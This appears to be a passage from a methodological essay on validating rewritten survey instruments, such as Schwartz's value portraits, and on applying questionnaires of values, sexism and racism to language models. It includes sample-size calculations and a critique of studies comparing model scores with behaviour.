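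The average importance of the ten values matched much more closely across the two instruments. The averages correlated at 0.95 in the Israeli sample and 0.99 among German students. The correlation was 0.83 in Italy, but there different people completed the two instruments, a year apart. Even at a correlation of 0.95, a value's rank can change noticeably; achievement, for example, ranked third among the Israeli students in the older survey and sixth with the portraits. In a later Dutch and British pilot it ranked ninth, lower than in any earlier European sample. Schwartz suspected that one of the portraits sounded undesirable, and the final version replaced "He likes to impress other people" with "He hopes people will recognize his achievements."

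Scores on the portraits also correlated with people's other characteristics largely as the theory predicted. Economics students gave power an average of 3.54, against 2.66 among humanities students, and religious people valued tradition more. However, the negative link found earlier between stimulation and religiosity was no longer clear. In the Ugandan sample and among Black South Africans, a few of the ten values were hard to tell apart, but the older survey had done much worse in both countries. A rewrite can therefore improve on the original, and when it does, perfect agreement between the two is the wrong goal.

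Most of these results come from versions with 29 or 40 portraits. Saris and colleagues describe how early tests of the 21-portrait version had trouble separating the ten values. A shortened questionnaire therefore needs to be tested again, even when the remaining items keep their wording.

### What centring corrects, and what it spreads

For the portraits, GESIS recommends *centring*, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings. Schwartz accepts this method but prefers to include the average as a control variable when relating values to something else. Both methods remove the effect of the average and leave the relative importance of the values, which he considers the better guide to behaviour because most choices involve a trade-off between several values.

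When researchers rewrite only part of a questionnaire, centring can change the scores for values whose wording stayed the same. Suppose a new wording makes both achievement portraits sound worse, and everyone rates them one point lower. The average over all 21 portraits falls by 2/21, or about 0.10. After centring, achievement has dropped by about 0.90 and every other value has risen by about 0.10, although nobody changed their answers about the other values. Researchers comparing the two versions should therefore also look at the raw ratings.

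### One portrait or two questions?

The survey's methodologists doubted whether each portrait measured a single thing. The portrait for stimulation has one sentence about wanting an exciting life and another about looking for adventures and liking risks. A respondent might want excitement but dislike risk, so he wouldn't know which sentence to answer.

The pilot study tested whether the two sentences in a portrait measure the same thing. For three portraits, people rated the sentence about importance, the sentence about likes and wishes, and the whole portrait. Among about 200 Dutch respondents, ratings of the two sentences correlated at 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95 after correction for random error. These correlations were statistically below 1, so the sentences didn't measure exactly the same thing. The methodologists still decided that they did "for all practical purposes", and kept the two-sentence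 portraits.

They made that decision after seeing the results. Whether 0.85 is close enough depends on how a researcher plans to use the scores, and it is safer to decide this before collecting the data.

### A procedure for testing a rewrite

Survey researchers can combine the checks that Schwartz and others have used into a procedure for any rewritten questionnaire. The first step is to keep a written record of every change. For Q131, which asks how secure people feel, the record would cover the stem, the answer options and their order, the neighbouring questions and the scoring. If the new version gives different results, researchers can use the record to identify which changes might be responsible and test them separately.

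Next, several people who didn't write the new items judge what the items mean. The judges should see each item exactly as respondents will. If they see the original options too, they could easily miss an ambiguity like the one in "I attend religious services less often". It also helps to ask the judges who else could agree with the sentence, since this identifies people the writer hadn't thought of.

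Judges are usually experts, so researchers also need to interview ordinary respondents. The respondents answer the new item and then explain their answer in their own words. Twenty or thirty interviews can reveal a misunderstanding that no judge expected, though they can't show how common it is.

The main test is a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to the old or new version. The groups should hold the same values on average, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the rewriting. The experiment also detects a shift that affects all the items together, which tests of measurement invariance can miss.

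Such an experiment needs more people than one might expect. Suppose 50% agree with the old version and 55% with the new one. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two proportions. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time, the number of people per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

With 200 people per version, the experiment would detect the same difference only about one time in six. Detecting a ten-point difference, from 50% to 60%, takes about 385 people per version.

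To show that two versions are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would accept, then check that the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within that limit. Failing to find a difference does not show equivalence. If the limit is five percentage points and the true figure is 50% for both versions, the equivalence check needs about 1,710 people per version for an 80% chance of success.

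Some people have to answer both versions, because comparing random groups can't show whether the same individuals score high on both. They should preferably answer them weeks apart so that they don't just repeat their earlier answers. Another group should answer the old version twice. A correlation of 0.65 between the old and new versions is excellent if the old version correlates with itself at 0.70, but disappointing if it correlates with itself at 0.90.

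Researchers can then test measurement invariance between the two formats, as they do between countries. The test requires several items per value, so it can't be applied to a single rewritten question.

The last step is to compare how strongly each version correlates with something outside the questionnaire, such as attendance at religious services for a scale of religious values. The outside measure shouldn't use the same format as either version. This step also needs a large sample, about 1,380 people per version to tell a correlation of 0.30 from one of 0.20.

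A questionnaire for language models needs additional checks, because models have response biases that may differ from people's. Half of the items should be reverse-keyed, and each item should have several paraphrases, each shown with its options in both orders. Five paraphrases would give ten prompts per item. The outside measure has to be something the model does, such as the advice it gives users, and whoever scores that advice shouldn't know the model's questionnaire results.

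### When reviewers approve and respondents disagree

None of the language-model projects described so far completed the whole procedure, but several carried out parts of it. Dang and colleagues had both reviewers and respondents check their scenarios, and the two checks gave quite different results. The reviewers were two people, one from India and one from Vietnam, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They judged whether each of 300 scenarios fitted its topic, favoured neither option and was realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed.

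But a scenario failed only if two of the three reviewers rejected it, and they rarely objected to the same ones. All three approved 239 scenarios. The two human reviewers gave the same verdict on 87% of the scenarios, slightly less than the 88% expected by chance given how seldom each rejected anything. These rates imply that they never both rejected the same scenario. Dang and colleagues correctly point out that agreement statistics behave oddly when nearly everything passes, but a second pair of reviewers might well have rejected a different handful of scenarios.

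The 65 Vietnamese respondents answered the ten original survey questions and three scenarios on each topic. Their survey and scenario answers were significantly related for six topics on at least one of two statistical tests. The correlations were 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. Abortion reached significance in a regression, although its correlation was only 0.07. The sixth topic, trust, had a correlation of −0.30. People who gave more trusting survey answers tended to choose the less trusting option in the scenarios, so this result counts against the scenarios.

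Dang and colleagues give sensible reasons for some of the failures. The happiness scenarios made people choose between happiness and duty, while the survey question is about how happy they are. The postmaterialist scenarios were about personal choices, while the survey question is about goals for the country. A written record of the changes would have revealed both problems before anyone answered a question. The sample may also have been too small, since a study of 65 people misses a true correlation of 0.30 about a third of the time, even before correcting for ten tests. Each scenario got only six or seven answers on average, which is too few to judge scenarios one by one.

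### Items chosen by the people who hold the values

Labels that seem obvious to reviewers can be wrong. In collections such as ValueNet and FULCRA, a person or a model has labeled the value that each text expresses. *Value Portrait* sampled texts from both, had people rate how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and compared these ratings with the same people's scores on Schwartz's 21 portraits. If a text expresses benevolence, people who value benevolence should find it more like their own thinking. Only 5% of the sampled ValueNet items and 10% of the sampled FULCRA items matched their labels in this way.

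The team had no more success when they had GPT-4o write replies to express a chosen value, as 11% of the replies matched it. So they used correlations to determine which values each reply matched. They took 104 requests for advice and other questions, mostly from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each of the 520 replies on the scale that Schwartz uses for the portraits. Of the 5,200 possible correlations between a reply and a value, 549 were significant and stronger than 0.3, whether positive or negative.

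This is closer to Schwartz's own method than anything else in the research on language models, but it used only 46 people. In a sample that size, a correlation beyond 0.3 arises by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 of the 5,200 correlations would have qualified even if none of the replies were related to any value. The actual total was 549, so many of the links must be real, but a good share may be due to chance. Giving the selected replies to new people would show which links appear again.

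Using the same answer scale for the replies and the portraits may also have raised the correlation. People who readily choose "like me" will tend to do so on both, so unless the researchers correct for this tendency, the answers will correlate even if the two measure different values.

The finished benchmark averages each model's answers over six prompts (three wordings, each with the options in both orders) and centres the scores. Across 44 models, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.76 and 0.96. But the benchmark keeps only replies that correlate positively with a value, so every item is forward-keyed, and the high alphas may partly reflect the agreement bias that Meyer and colleagues found. The team also found replies that correlate negatively with a value, which could serve as the missing reverse-keyed items.

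### Portraits and everyday scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 Reddit posts into 15,000 scenario-based multiple-choice questions, each with four possible actions that represent different values in Schwartz's theory. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 Americans answered about 110 each. Both the models and the people also completed the 40 portraits.

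Across the ten values, the correlation between the portrait scores and the choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 on average for the models. When Schwartz replaced abstract values with portraits, the corresponding correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. With only ten values, an estimate such as 0.41 is very imprecise, but the true correlation is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.9.

Huang and colleagues interpret the weak link as a gap between knowing and doing, in which people and models declare some values and act on others. It's also possible that the scenarios don't measure the values very well. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the actions, and two experts who looked at 50 questions could pick out the action for a given value 91% of the time. This shows that the experts could recognise the value in an action, but not that people who hold the value would choose that action. Experts could probably recognise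 many of the ValueNet labels too, yet people who held those values mostly didn't prefer the texts labelled with them.

Another possible explanation is that some actions were simply better advice than others. If a man asks how to repair his marriage, the benevolent suggestion will usually be more sensible than the one about power, and someone who cares a great deal about power could see that too. This could explain why ten models from American and Chinese companies had value profiles in the scenarios that correlated at 0.99 or more with each other, and why their average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. The models may also have nearly identical values.

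To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether people who value power choose the power option more often than other people do. The averages aren't enough, because they show only which options are popular.

### Scores that fail to predict behaviour

Jung and colleagues compared models' scores with their behavior, a check the other studies left out. They tested 17 models with established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. For each scale they wrote paraphrases with the help of GPT-5, and had 150 Americans answer both versions. This gave them a human standard for consistency, since people also change some of their answers when the wording changes. Most of the models' consistency was within the normal human range.

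Reversing the answer options disrupted the answers more. Qwen2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale. Scores on different scales were still related as they are in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores. The correlation was 0.47, which is borderline statistically significant with 17 models.

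To measure behaviour, the models were asked to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Scale scores were weakly or negatively related to behaviour. Larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale than smaller ones from the same family, yet showed more bias in their neighbourhood recommendations.

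Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The scale would then measure how well a model recognises an offensive statement. To measure behaviour, they counted stereotyped words in the letters, but a letter that calls a woman "warm" may reflect a habit of language more than the hostile beliefs on the scale. A low correlation between a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour can mean that either one is wrong or that they measure different things.

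### Can evidence from people carry over to models?

The scales in that study had passed many tests with people, and researchers had linked them to human behaviour. The models could read all the wording, but their scores didn't predict what they did. This may be because validity depends on the kind of respondent as well as the wording. When a woman rates a piece of advice as very similar to her own thoughts, her values are part of the reason. A model might give the same rating because it would have written similar advice, or because the advice sounds kind and its training favours kind answers.

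Language models learn from human writing, so an item that people associate with a value should have the same association for a model. Four of the models that Huang and colleagues tested could find the action that matched a named value 89% of the time, which is good evidence that the meaning of the items carries over. This doesn't show that the scores carry over too, because a model can recognise the benevolent option without being any more inclined to choose it.

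This matters less when a model only has to predict which statement a person would choose, because human validation shows how people understand the statements. A score meant to describe the model itself also needs evidence from models.

Comparisons between models and people can also mix two instruments. *Value Portrait* reports that GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, whereas in the European Social Survey women scored 0.11 higher than men. The paper concludes that GPT-4o has a biased picture of the sexes, which may be right. But the model rated replies to requests for advice, while the Europeans rated portraits. Comparing GPT-4o with the 681 people who helped build the benchmark would be fairer, because they rated the same replies.

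Validating a scale also requires differences between individuals, and it is still unclear what counts as an individual among language models. If each character a model plays counts as an individual, the results may depend on which characters the researcher invents. Jung and colleagues instead counted each model as one individual. They didn't calculate Cronbach's alpha or run a factor analysis, because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

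Counting each model as one individual limits what any study can find, because there are few models. Researchers need about 29 independent models to detect a correlation of 0.50 between a score and behaviour 80% of the time, and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.30 as reliably. Jung and colleagues had 16 models that could do the behavioural tasks, and four of those were different sizes of Google's Gemma 3.
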